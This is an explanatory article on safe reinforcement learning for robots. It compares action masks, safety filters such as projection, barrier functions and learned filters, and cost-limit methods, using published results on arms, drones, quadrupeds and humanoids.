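A robot can damage itself without hitting anything, for example when a policy that outputs target angles jumps from 0.1 to 0.8 radians between two decisions, which no motor can follow. *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning* (Kiemel, 2024) defines the actions so that every action produces a movement within the joint's limits on position, speed, acceleration and *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes.

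At each decision, the program works out the highest and the lowest acceleration the joint could have at the next decision and still be able to stop in time without breaking any limit. The policy then outputs a number $u$ between −1 and 1, which selects a point between these two:

$$a_{t+1} = a_{\text{low}} + \frac{1+u}{2}\,(a_{\text{high}} - a_{\text{low}})$$

If the range is −2 to 4 radians per second squared, $u = 0.5$ gives an acceleration of 2.5. The highest and lowest accelerations each belong to a complete movement that ends at a standstill. A fixed mixture of two such movements lies between them in position, speed, acceleration and jerk, so it can't break a limit that both satisfy. The joint can continue with the same mixture at the next decision, so a valid movement always remains. This is the same induction argument as for the braking robot.

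Simple intervals work well here because one joint's limits don't depend on the other joints. Kiemel trained a simulated seven-joint arm to move as fast as possible on average, and then generated 1,000 five-second movements. With these intervals and 240 decisions per second, the arm averaged 91% of its maximum speed (the best possible is 92%) and never broke a position or speed limit. An arm trained with a gradual penalty near the limits averaged 51% and broke them in 8% of the movements. An arm that lost the whole reward for any step in which it broke a limit averaged 71% and broke limits in 53% of the movements.

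This guarantee assumes that the motors follow the planned movement accurately. It doesn't cover collisions or excessive torque, which depend on all the joints together, so Kiemel handles those with a separate check and a backup policy. He also ran the method on a real industrial arm, which learned to balance a ball on a plate while following a path.

### Gaps, many joints and the ground

Legged robots often face safe sets that are split into separate parts. Suppose a foot can land on a stone 20 to 30 cm ahead or on another 50 to 60 cm ahead, with water in between. The midpoint of the safe positions, 40 cm, is in the water, and no other centre makes the set star-shaped, so a ray mask could use only one of the stones. Stolz and colleagues describe such disjoint sets as a limitation of their method and suggest combining discrete and continuous choices. The robot could first pick a stone from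 a masked list, then use a continuous mask to place its foot on it.

Masking is also harder for robots with many joints. In the experiments by Stolz and colleagues, the safe sets that changed with the state had at most four command dimensions, and the six-motor walker's safe set was fixed. For a robot with twelve joints, the distributional mask would need 1,728 sampling rounds per command. X-Safe can handle seven joints because it only checks poses for collisions, but it provides no hard guarantee and doesn't account for momentum.

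Contact with the ground may be the hardest part. When a foot lands, the forces on the body change abruptly, so a linear model fitted just before the landing predicts poorly what happens just after. A walking robot also can't avoid contact the way an arm working in a bin can. Kiemel's experiments include ARMAR-4, a simulated two-legged humanoid. Its joint movements stayed within their limits by construction, but it still had to learn from rewards how not to fall over.

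## How does masking compare with correcting an action after it is chosen?

Masking requires knowing the set of safe actions before the policy chooses one, which is difficult for a robot with many joints or one whose feet repeatedly hit the ground. A safety filter needs less information because it lets the policy choose any action, then checks only that action and changes it if it fails the check.

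Krasowski and colleagues found 47 papers on learning methods with hard guarantees. The most common approach was action replacement, which corrects an action after it is chosen.

### Replacing the action or moving it

Suppose a small wheeled robot rolls back and forth between two walls 0.8 metres apart. Its commands are speeds from −1 to 1 metre per second. Midway between the walls, only speeds from −0.4 to 0.4 are safe, but the policy proposes 0.5.

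*Action replacement* discards the 0.5 and substitutes another safe command. This can be a random draw from the safe range or the command of a backup controller, which here could simply stop the robot. *Action projection* looks for the nearest safe command instead:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \|\hat a - a\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

| Method | Policy proposes 0.5 (unsafe) | Policy proposes 0.3 (safe) |
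|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | anything from −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Backup controller that stops | 0 | 0.3 |
| Projection | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Interval mask | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Hyperbolic ray mask | 0.34 | 0.26 |

Replacement and projection leave safe commands alone, while both masks in the table change them.

Projection requires a measure of distance, which a list of actions may not have. For example, there is no clear way to decide whether "lift leg 2" or "wait" is closer to "lift leg 1". Replacement works on any list, but it changes the policy's preferences more than a mask does. In the earlier five-action example, masking leg 1 raised the probability of waiting from 0.03 to 0.05. Random replacement would spread leg 1's 0.40 evenly over the four safe actions, raising the probability of waiting to 0.13. A backup controller that always waits would raise it to 0.43.

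Some designs stay closer to the policy's choice. The shield by Alshiekh and colleagues can take a ranked list of actions from the learner and execute the highest-ranked one that passes the safety check. If the policy always takes its top choice, this gives the same action as a mask, usually with fewer checks. For continuous commands, Krasowski and colleagues describe a method that randomly samples commands near the unsafe one and executes the closest safe sample, calling the backup controller only if no sample is safe.

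### Control barrier functions

Many projection methods define the safe commands with a control barrier function $h$, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. If the state changes according to $\dot s = m(s) + b(s)\,a$, the command must satisfy

$$\nabla h(s)\cdot\big(m(s) + b(s)\,a\big) \ \ge\ -\alpha(h(s))$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The engineer chooses $\alpha$, an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The condition therefore lets $h$ fall, but more slowly as the robot nears the edge of the safe set, and not at all at the edge.

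For the robot between the walls, let $h$ be the distance to the wall ahead. This distance shrinks at the robot's speed $v$, so with $\alpha(h) = h$ the condition is $v \le h$. The robot may move at up to 0.4 metres per second when it is 0.4 metres from the wall, but only up to 0.1 metres per second when it is 0.1 metres away. The same rule for the wall behind gives the other end of the safe range.

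This choice of $h$ works only because the robot reaches any commanded speed immediately. For the braking robot from earlier, the action sets the acceleration, so distance alone doesn't determine whether the robot can still stop. A suitable function for it is $h = d - v^2/4$, the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. When $h$ is zero, the condition allows only full braking. The engineer must already know a control invariant set to find this function. Krasowski and colleagues note that finding $h$ is difficult, especially when obstacles move.

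Once the engineer has $h$, software can quickly find the nearest permitted command. The condition is linear in the command, so the search is a *quadratic program*, a standard optimisation problem. Some designs also train a neural network to predict the correction and apply it first. The corrected command is often already safe, so the quadratic program does not need to be solved.

### Planning a path to safety

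A *predictive safety filter* avoids the need for a formula describing the whole safe set. At each decision it plans $L$ actions ahead:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{L-1}} \|a_0 - a\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{l+1} = g(s_l, a_l),\quad s_l \in S_{\text{safe}},\quad s_L \in M$$

Here $a$ is the policy's proposal, $g$ is a model of the robot, and $M$ is a control invariant set where the plan must end. The set $M$ can be simple, such as standing still away from the wall. The robot executes only $a_0$ and then plans again.

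For example, the braking robot may be moving at 2 metres per second when its policy proposes keeping that speed for half a second. If the wall is 2.3 metres away, the robot can do that, then brake and stop 0.3 metres from the wall, so the filter leaves the action unchanged. If the wall is 1.5 metres away, the robot could not stop in time after doing that, so the filter replaces the action with the closest command that still allows it to stop, which is to brake at about 0.9 metres per second squared.

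If the solver finds no new plan, the robot follows the rest of its previous one. For fast systems, versions that account for disturbances often require a linear model. People and other moving obstacles are also hard to include, because a safe place to stop now may not be safe later.

Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors sometimes left a projection problem with no solution, so a robot that uses projection also needs a fallback.

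### What does a learner record after a correction?

Suppose the policy draws its speeds from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3. About 37% of its commands exceed the upper safe limit of 0.4, and projection changes each of these to exactly 0.4. The robot therefore tries that limit much more often than any speed inside the safe range.

Those commands also leave the robot with fewer options. After half a second at 0.4 metres per second, it is 0.2 metres from the wall, and its speed limit in that direction has fallen to 0.2 metres per second. Krasowski and colleagues observed this in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly left a very small safe set.

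Random replacement spreads the same 37% over the whole safe range. This helps the robot explore but makes it harder to use what it has already learned.

The learner must also decide which action to credit. Suppose the robot proposed 0.5, executed 0.4 and earned a reward of 1. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways of recording this, shown here with a penalty of 0.2:

| Recorded action | Entry | Where it suits |
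|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 earned 1 | On-policy methods such as PPO |
| Original, with a penalty | 0.5 earned 0.8 | Most cases, if the penalty doesn't distort the task |
| Executed | 0.4 earned 1 | Off-policy methods, mainly with projection |
| Both | 0.5 earned 0.8, and 0.4 earned 1 | Off-policy methods, mainly with projection |

Crediting the original action is valid if the learner treats the filter as part of the environment, because proposing 0.5 did lead to that reward. Crediting the executed action describes the physical event more accurately, but PPO is designed for actions sampled from its own policy, and here the filter chose the action.

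Masks avoid this problem, though with a continuous mask the learner has to record the original command.

### The 2022–23 benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and keeping a drone hovering in a vertical plane. They used TD3, SAC, DQN, and PPO with both discrete and continuous actions, and ran each configuration with ten random seeds. All three methods used the same control invariant set, so they differed only in how they kept unsafe actions from the robot.

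None of the three methods allowed any safety violations. Without protection, three of the five learners had violation rates of 94% to 96% on the drone after training.

The table shows the average reward on the drone task after training, for three of the five settings. The learners recorded the original action without a penalty. Values closer to zero are better.

| | TD3 | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete |
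|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | −0.90 | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Random replacement | −0.19 | −0.39 | −0.13 |
| Backup controller | −0.26 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Projection | −0.25 | −0.31 | −0.34 |
| Mask | −0.16 | −0.43 | −0.25 |

Replacement did best on average during training across all five settings, but no method was best in every setting. Masking had the best result with TD3 and the worst of the four protected results with continuous PPO.

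A fixed penalty for each intervention improved the results of both replacement and projection on average. With discrete PPO, it raised the backup controller's result from −0.34 to −0.19 and projection's from −0.34 to −0.24. With continuous PPO, however, the backup controller's result fell from −0.27 to −0.31.

Which action was recorded mattered most for PPO. When discrete PPO with random replacement recorded the executed action instead of the original one, its result dropped from −0.13 to −0.42, and the filter intervened in 82% of steps. The same change made almost no difference to TD3, which is off-policy.

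Projection also had to correct trained policies more often than replacement did. With SAC, projection changed 52% of commands after training, compared with 5% for random replacement. This is probably because projection executes a command close to the one the policy proposed, so training does little to discourage unsafe proposals. A random command usually gives a worse result, which teaches the policy to stay inside the safe set.

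The ranking of the methods may not apply to larger robots. The drone has six state dimensions and two commands, and the pendulum has two state dimensions and one command. Most variants on the pendulum ended with almost the same reward, so that task is weak evidence of which is best. The researchers also needed a description of the safe set, which takes too much computation for larger systems.

The continuous mask was also at a disadvantage because the benchmark used the interval mask, which excluded safe commands that the other methods could use. The more flexible masks by Stolz and colleagues roughly matched or beat random replacement, so the benchmark's mixed results are weak evidence against continuous masking in general.

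Other comparisons are also inconclusive. In one study that Krasowski and colleagues review, a car's cruise-control agent learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. In another driving study, the agent with masking reached the goal less often than the one with projection, but it had only three actions to choose from.

### Should the filter belong to the policy or the environment?

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* that projection can make learning difficult because it turns many unsafe actions into the same safe one, so all of them earn the same reward. They call this problem *action aliasing*. In the example with the walls, 0.5 and 0.9 both become 0.4, so a learner that proposes 0.9 gets no information that 0.5 is closer to the safe range.

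With several motors, the learner loses only part of this information. For the earlier drone, whose two rotor commands may differ by at most 0.2, projection turns both (0.9, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.4) into (0.7, 0.5). The learner can still find out whether both rotors should spin faster, but not whether the difference between them should shrink. At a corner of the safe set, where two limits meet, it may learn nothing about either direction.

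During training, engineers can treat projection as part of the environment, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. Alternatively, they can make it the last layer of the policy and calculate how each correction depends on the original command, which takes more computation.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same under both designs. For some methods with stochastic policies, such as A2C, the two designs also produce identical updates at every step. The proofs don't cover PPO or SAC, which modify the basic policy gradient.

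The designs differ for deterministic policies, which always give the same command in the same state. These methods usually train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the value of each action, and then adjust the policy's command to raise that value. If the filter belongs to the environment, a perfect critic gives every proposed speed above 0.4 the same value, so it gives the policy no direction in which to adjust. If the filter belongs to the policy, it projects every proposed speed above 0.4 to 0.4, so the gradient for those proposals is exactly zero.

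An inaccurate critic can help in the first design, because its errors may give the policy a nonzero gradient to follow. The zero gradient in the second design remains regardless of the critic's accuracy. In the experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy.

The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

$$r' = r - w\,\|a - a_{\text{exec}}\|^2$$

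With $w = 1$, the penalty is 0.01 for proposing 0.5 and 0.25 for proposing 0.9, which pushes the learner back towards 0.4. A fixed penalty would be the same for both. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which proportional penalties often outperformed fixed ones, and they also cite tests on a real quadrotor that supported this result.

In principle, this penalty doesn't lower the best possible return, because a policy that proposes 0.5 could propose 0.4 instead and produce the same motion without a penalty. But a policy that adds random noise to its commands would probably stay some way inside the limit to avoid accidental penalties.

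If the filter is part of the policy, a reward penalty doesn't remove the zero gradient, so the penalty has to enter the policy's update directly. With suitable penalties, this design matched or outperformed treating the filter as part of the environment in a range of tasks.

### Does a filter limit what the robot can learn?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a robot with a perfect filter can still perform as well as the best safe policy, even though the filter blocks some actions.

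They call a filter perfect if it meets two conditions in the largest possible control invariant set:

1. It always executes an action that keeps the robot inside the set.
2. It never changes an action that would have kept the robot inside anyway.

The filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the learner can still reach the best safe return. It corrects every other policy into a safe one, which can't do better than that. An algorithm that would find the best policy in an ordinary environment can therefore find the best safe policy in the filtered one.

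The proof covers any filter that meets the two conditions, whether it replaces an unsafe action with a random safe one, switches to a backup controller or projects to the nearest safe action. A mask that permits the same safe actions also leaves the same safe policies available. In the ideal case, the robot can therefore eventually perform equally well with any of these methods, but how fast it learns differs between them.

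Real filters rarely meet these conditions. The theorem requires that the robot start in the safe set and that the environment's rules not change. It also requires the largest safe set, which exact methods can compute only for very small systems. A cautious filter that allowed only speeds up to 0.2 in the example would prevent violations but could lower the best return the robot can achieve.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car with more than 40 observed quantities. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or a wall. In the other, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a wall. Both filters used a learned backup policy. One relied on a neural network's estimate of whether an action was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car could then stop.

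The filter that simulated the stop allowed no violations in either task across five random seeds. The filter that relied on the network's estimate allowed some, but fewer than occurred with an unfiltered SAC learner or one that limited average cost. The filtered learners matched the others' returns on the first task, and the filter that simulated the stop led to a higher return on the second.

The zero violations are convincing for a simulated car, which can always stop to stay safe. A physical robot would have to make the same predictions with an imperfect model, and a legged robot can't always stop safely.

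The theorem also assumes that the robot keeps using the same filter after training. Walter and colleagues explain why the filter should also be on during training. A policy trained without the filter may come to depend on unsafe actions. If the engineer adds the filter later, the robot may perform badly or fail because it never learned a safe alternative.

### A learned filter on a humanoid

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. The robot has to keep its whole body out of a protected area, such as the space around a person. The filter works without a formula for the safe set or a model of the robot's motion.

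FAITH first trains a safety critic, $Q_h(s,a)$. This network estimates how far the robot would enter the protected area at the worst moment if it took action $a$ and then acted as safely as possible. The exact version satisfies

$$Q_h(s,a) = \max\left\{h(s),\ \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a')\right\}$$

$h(s)$ measures how far the robot is currently inside the area. Positive values of $h$ are unsafe, which is the opposite of the sign convention for control barrier functions. An action with $Q_h \le 0$ should let the robot stay out of the area indefinitely.

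A second network serves as the filter. It takes the proposed action and outputs a correction, which it learns by minimising

$$\|a_{\text{exec}} - a\|^2 + \lambda\,\max\{0,\ Q_h(s, a_{\text{exec}}) + \delta\}$$

The first term favors small corrections, and the second penalizes actions that are unsafe by the critic's estimate, with a margin $\delta$. The robot gets its correction from a single pass through a network instead of solving an optimization problem.

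This also lets the filter work when no safe action exists. Ordinary projection is undefined in that case because the safe set is empty. With a large $\lambda$, FAITH moves towards the action with the lowest predicted harm, without a separate recovery controller.

The task policy learns with PPO through the filter. It records its original actions and receives no penalty for interventions.

Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with a barrier-function filter that used a much simpler model of the robot to correct an ordinary policy's walking speed. They ran 4,096 simulated episodes of each of two tasks, one in which the robot had to walk and one in which it also received a push at the start.

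| | Safe episodes, walking | Return, walking | Safe episodes, pushed | Return, pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Barrier filter, strictest setting | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Barrier filter, looser setting | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

In the walking tests, FAITH was as safe as the strictest barrier filter and earned 97% of the return achieved with no filter. The looser barrier filter earned almost the same return, but about 12 of its episodes were unsafe, compared with two for FAITH.

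The advantage after a push is less clear. FAITH's lead of 0.9 percentage points over the strictest barrier filter could be due to chance, and its return was much lower. With FAITH, the robot sometimes gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area. A fall did not count as unsafe, which makes sense for protecting a person but not the robot.

The barrier filter's policy had also trained without its filter, so the comparison can't show how much of FAITH's advantage comes from the filter itself. Training with the filter seems to matter a lot. In a test with the simulated car and circle, FAITH's return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 when it trained without the filter, and its share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 98.4%.

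An engineer still has to choose the penalty weight $\lambda$ carefully. In a simple task with one position and one speed, halving the maximum weight lowered the share of safe episodes only from 100% to 99.99%, but reducing it to a quarter of its original value lowered the share to 0.01%.

Zhang and colleagues state that FAITH has no formal safety guarantee. Its critic learns from unsafe experiences, so this training should happen in simulation. They demonstrated the trained controller on a real G1 next to boxes that stood in for a person, but didn't measure how often it stayed safe.

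### Choosing a method

For a short list of actions, a mask is easy to build and gives the learner accurate data. But masking requires more checks as the list grows, while using a backup controller to replace an unsafe action requires only a single check.

For continuous commands, the choice depends mainly on what the engineer knows about the robot:

| What the engineer has | Method to try first | Work at each decision |
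|---|---|---|
| A short list of actions and a fast check | Mask | One check per action |
| A fast check and a trusted backup controller | Replacement, with a penalty for interventions | One check |
| A convex safe set that the robot can compute quickly | Ray or generator mask | Finding the set and fitting the command to it |
| A control barrier function | Projection, with a penalty that grows with the correction | One quadratic program |
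| A good model and a known safe place to stop | Predictive filter | Planning several steps ahead |
| A simulator, but no usable model or safe set | Learned filter | One extra network pass, without a hard guarantee |

Krasowski and colleagues found that replacement was easier to build than projection and intervened less often, so they would not recommend projection unless an engineer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller. The later work on penalties weakens the case against projection, but nobody has repeated the full comparison on a walking robot.

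## How does ruling actions out compare with penalties and cost limits?

Penalties and cost limits change only the learner's objective, so they don't rule actions out as masks and safety filters do. A fixed penalty deducts reward for falling, and the engineer has to guess how large the deduction must be to make falls rare enough. A cost limit lets the engineer set how many falls are acceptable instead, and the algorithm finds the deduction.

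### A penalty that adjusts itself

The standard framework for cost limits is the *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step the robot receives a reward and also a cost, such as 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ collects per episode on average, and $J_C(\pi)$ its average total cost. The learner has to solve

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

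where $d$ is the limit. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

The *Lagrangian method* turns this into ordinary reinforcement learning by putting a price $\lambda$, called the multiplier, on each unit of cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

While $\lambda$ stays fixed, this amounts to deducting $\lambda c$ from the reward at every step. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm compares the measured cost $\hat J_C$ with the limit and adjusts the price:

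$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\}$$

Suppose the limit is 0.01 falls per episode, the step size $\eta$ is 10, and the robot fell in 5 of the last 100 episodes. The multiplier rises by $10 \times (0.05 - 0.01) = 0.4$. After a batch without falls, it would drop by 0.1.

The multiplier can take many updates to adjust. Suppose a robot has a fast gait with a reward of 10 per episode and a 5% chance of falling, and a careful gait with a reward of 9 and a 0.5% chance of falling. The careful gait becomes the better choice only when $\lambda$ exceeds $1/0.045$, or about 22.2. Starting from zero, that takes 56 updates, and the robot uses the fast gait throughout. Once it switches, the multiplier drops by 0.05 per update, so after four updates the fast gait becomes the better choice again. If the learner always switches completely, it eventually alternates between one batch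 of the fast gait and eight of the careful one. Its long-run average is exactly 0.01 falls per episode, but it never settles on one policy. A larger step size would shorten the initial delay but make the multiplier swing more widely.

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) describe Lagrangian methods as sensitive to their settings and often unstable. They instead add the term $\log(d - J_C)/t$ to the objective for each limit, where $J_C$ is the policy's cost and $d$ is the limit. This term pushes the policy away from the limit with strength $1/\big(t\,(d - J_C)\big)$. With $t = 100$, the strength is 1 when the cost is 0.01 below the limit and 10 when it is 0.001 below. An untrained policy's cost is usually above the limit, where the logarithm is undefined, so the algorithm temporarily sets the limit just above the current cost and tightens it as the policy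 improves.

### What a limit of 0.01 permits

A cost limit can allow a policy that falls once in a hundred episodes, or about 100 times in 10,000, while a hard constraint forbids every fall.

The limit also doesn't control where the falls happen. Suppose one training episode in a hundred contains a steep staircase, and the robot falls on it every time but nowhere else. Its expected cost is 0.01, so training ends successfully. With the same policy, the robot would fall constantly in a building full of steep staircases.

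It is also hard to measure whether a policy meets a low limit. If the limit is 0.01 falls per episode, a policy exactly at the limit has a 37% chance of completing a batch of 100 episodes without a fall, and one that falls twice as often has a 13% chance. After a batch without falls, the algorithm estimates a cost of zero and lowers the multiplier, even if the policy exceeds the limit.

### Falls are free in simulation

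Most learned walking controllers rely on penalties, and some now use cost limits. The main reason is that they train in simulation. Kim and colleagues chose methods that don't protect the robot while it explores because they consider safe exploration unimportant in simulation.

Simulation gives a policy a lot of practice. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) spent about an hour on one graphics card training a policy to walk on flat ground, with 4,096 simulated robots running at once. Based on their settings, that is nearly 200 million decisions, or about 45 days of walking for a single robot.

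The other reason is that a cost is much easier to write than a mask. To charge for a knee hitting the ground, the program only has to detect that it has happened. To mask the actions that lead to it, the program has to predict it, several steps ahead and under every disturbance the robot might meet. Krasowski and colleagues name this as the main advantage of putting safety in the objective: the learner finds out about safety from experience, so nobody has to supply an explicit model. (The simulator is itself a model, of course, but nobody has to prove that it covers everything the real robot could do.)

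This is a strong argument about damage during training, but it doesn't cover the finished policy or any further training on the real robot.

### Eleven limits instead of a dozen penalties

Kim and colleagues mainly wanted to save engineers' time. They count between 6 and 14 reward terms in earlier walking controllers, and say that tuning the weights often takes months. Their controller has three reward terms and 11 constraints. Some constraints cap the probability of an event, such as a joint exceeding its speed limit or the body touching the ground. Others cap an average, such as how fast the feet slide while in contact with the ground.

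In a small simulated example, a robot had to trot forward without dragging its body or slipping. With penalties, the researchers had to raise the weight on body contact from 1 to 100 to 10,000 before the contact stopped. A weight of 10,000 on slipping then spoiled the forward motion, so they had to reduce it. Tuning the penalties took nine rounds, compared with three for setting limits. The exact counts mean little because the researchers did the tuning themselves and knew which method they favored. But there is a convincing reason for the gap, which is that a limit of 0.1 metres per second has a physical meaning that a weight of 10,000 lacks.

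Kim and colleagues used the same framework to train policies in simulation for six four-legged robots and the two-legged Atlas, with masses from 11 to 135 kg. They changed only one reward weight and a few limits that depend on body size between robots. They then ran the policies on two real four-legged robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, over slopes, stairs and loose planks.

They also checked three of the constraints on 25 minutes of outdoor data from Raibo. Each cost is the share of joint readings outside the allowed range. The costs were 0.007 for joint angles, 0.001 for joint speeds and 0.002 for torques, all far below the limit of 0.025, which is good evidence that the limits carried over to hardware. But if the log had 100 readings per second for each of the 12 joints, a cost of 0.007 corresponds to about 12,600 joint angles out of range. A hard constraint would have allowed none of these,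 though most were probably harmless, since the range describes desirable angles as well as possible ones.

Kim and colleagues considered setting the cost limit to zero but decided against it, because a policy that acts partly at random in an uncertain environment can hardly meet that limit.

### Shrinking future rewards

Chane-Sane and colleagues use a simpler method, and its name is short for "constraints as terminations". Whenever the robot breaks a constraint, the learner treats the episode as if it had ended with some probability $\delta$:

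$$\delta = \max_i\ p_i\,\min\left\{1,\ \frac{c_i^{+}}{c_i^{\max}}\right\}$$

Here $c_i^{+}$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds constraint $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ tracks the largest recent excess, and $p_i$ caps the probability. The simulated robot keeps walking, but the learner multiplies the current reward and all later ones by $1-\delta$.

For example, with a torque limit of 3 newton-metres, if a joint applies 3.5, the largest recent excess was 1, and the cap is 0.25, then $\delta$ is 0.125. The learner then counts all reward from that step on at 87.5% of its value. After ten such steps in a row, 26% of the future reward remains. Returning inside the limit quickly therefore preserves more reward, and a small excess reduces it less than a large one.

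The cap is 1 for knee and body collisions and hard foot impacts. Chane-Sane and colleagues call these constraints hard, but the robot can still break them because the cap only determines how much reward the learner loses.

With the cap set to 1 for all of the more than 60 constraints, the robot learned nothing and earned zero reward. A version that ended all future rewards at any violation also earned zero. The suggested explanation is that an untrained robot is always breaking some constraint, so it never receives useful feedback. With the gradual version, the robot learned to walk and exceeded the torque limit only 0.5% of the time in simulation. A competing cost-limit method exceeded it 8% of the time and earned a lower reward.

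The power limit on Stolz and colleagues' simulated walker had much the same effect on plain PPO, while the masked learners walked within the limit. So a strict rule can ruin learning if the robot has to discover it by breaking it, but do little harm if a mask enforces it from the first step. The comparison is slightly biased against cost limits, because the power rule was unusually easy to compute and plain PPO had no gradual penalty to learn from.

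Chane-Sane and colleagues then tested their policies on a real Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with 40 attempts per obstacle for each version:

| | Stairs, from the front | Stairs, sideways | Slope | Platform | Time over torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed as a reward | 100% | 42.5% | 97.5% | 77.5% | 0.5% |
| Speed as a constraint | 97.5% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 1.7% |
| Posture and gait rules always on | 50% | 40% | 30% | 17.5% | 3.7% |

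The second version crossed more obstacles but exceeded the torque limit more than three times as often. The learner had traded one constraint against another, which this kind of method allows. At the robot's 50 decisions per second, exceeding a limit even 0.5% of the time means doing so once every four seconds on average.

The third row shows that constraints, like masks, can be badly chosen. One posture rule keeps the body level, which is sensible on a flat floor, but a robot has to tilt to climb. In the other two versions, the posture and gait rules applied only on flat ground.

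### Bolt, a biped without feet or arms

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*, Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to Bolt, a robot that is harder to control. Bolt has two legs with three motors each. Its legs end in points rather than flat soles, so it can't balance by standing still, and it has no arms to swing for balance.

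Its constraints contain much domain knowledge. Some protect the hardware by limiting torques, joint speeds and foot forces, and others limit how far the body and joints may tilt. Exactly one foot should touch the ground during walking, and either both or neither during jumping. These two rules contradict each other, so walking and jumping need separately trained policies.

The policy went from simulation to the real robot without further training. Adjusted for leg length, Bolt's top forward speed was 0.54, slightly above the 0.5 typical of human walking. The robot stayed up when someone pulled a carpet from under it, and it made more than 50 jumps in a row. Roux and colleagues also pushed it more than 300 times, increasing the force until it fell.

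These results are impressive for such an unstable robot, but they measure its skill more than whether it met its constraints. Roux and colleagues report an average ground force of 90% of the robot's weight and take this to confirm that the limit on foot forces held in practice, but an average can't show whether individual footfalls exceeded the limit.

The most useful finding for safety is that the real robot collapsed as soon as it started when its policy was trained in a simulation without realistic joint friction. A policy can therefore meet its limits over millions of simulated steps and still fail immediately on a real robot. The usual remedy is to vary friction, masses, delays and sensor noise during training, so that the range covers the real robot's conditions. This makes failure less likely, but the cost limit still holds only on average over that range. *ECO* (2026) continues this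 kind of work by applying an energy constraint to humanoid walking.

A mask calculated from a model with the wrong friction could fail just as badly. But the engineer has stated that assumption and can test it separately, for instance by measuring the friction. With a trained policy, engineers often can't tell which details of the simulation matter until the robot falls.

### Has anyone compared them on the same robot?

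No published study appears to compare an action mask with a cost limit on the same walking robot. The closest evidence comes from a robot arm.

*Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that works much like a continuous mask. First, a network learns to turn any input $z$ into a feasible action, using only a model that reports whether an action is feasible. It is trained to spread those actions evenly over the whole feasible set. Then a second network learns the task by choosing $z$, so it searches almost entirely among feasible actions.

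Theile and colleagues report that action mapping outperformed both Lagrangian methods and projection on two simulated tasks. In one, an arm had to move its hand into a given pose among obstacles. In the other, a vehicle moving at constant speed had to plan a path. They report a larger advantage in the vehicle task, where the feasibility model was only approximate. This suggests that prior knowledge speeds up learning even when it is imperfect, though the Lagrangian methods did not have the feasibility model.

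Action mapping can also handle feasible sets in separate pieces, like the two stepping stones where the ray mask failed, though not perfectly. A standard network's output changes continuously with $z$, so somewhere between the inputs for the first stone and those for the second, it must produce a step into the water. Training can narrow that range of inputs but can't eliminate it. Theile and colleagues say they aren't aiming for guaranteed safety.

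*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a shield more directly, though not on robots. On two small simulated tasks, a PPO learner with a shield found a good policy much faster than constrained policy optimisation, a well-known cost-limit method. A Lagrangian version of PPO didn't converge, probably because its multiplier adjusted too slowly. The researchers had already raised the cost limit to 0.5 because both cost-limit methods seemed to perform poorly with smaller ones. Each result averages only three runs, and the shield's designers ran the comparison.

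The nearest comparison on a legged robot is *Agile But Safe* (2024). Its fast policy was trained with a penalty of 100 for each unwanted collision. It learned to avoid some obstacles but still wasn't safe, so a recovery policy takes over when a collision looks likely. A Lagrangian policy, which was trained with a cost limit, ran much slower on the same task. Because a recovery policy isn't a mask, this is better evidence that cost limits are weak than that masks work well.

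### When the difference matters

A cost limit is usually sensible for a small robot that learns in simulation and can survive a stumble. It is quick to set up. A mask would require engineers to predict which actions are unsafe, and few can do that for a trotting robot.

Masking compares better with cost limits when the robot learns on real hardware, because a cost limit describes only the policy that training should end with. In the example with two gaits, the robot fell about 280 times (in 5% of episodes, over 56 batches of 100) before the multiplier was high enough. A correct mask gives the same protection from the first episode onward. Engineers who can't build one often use a recovery policy instead.

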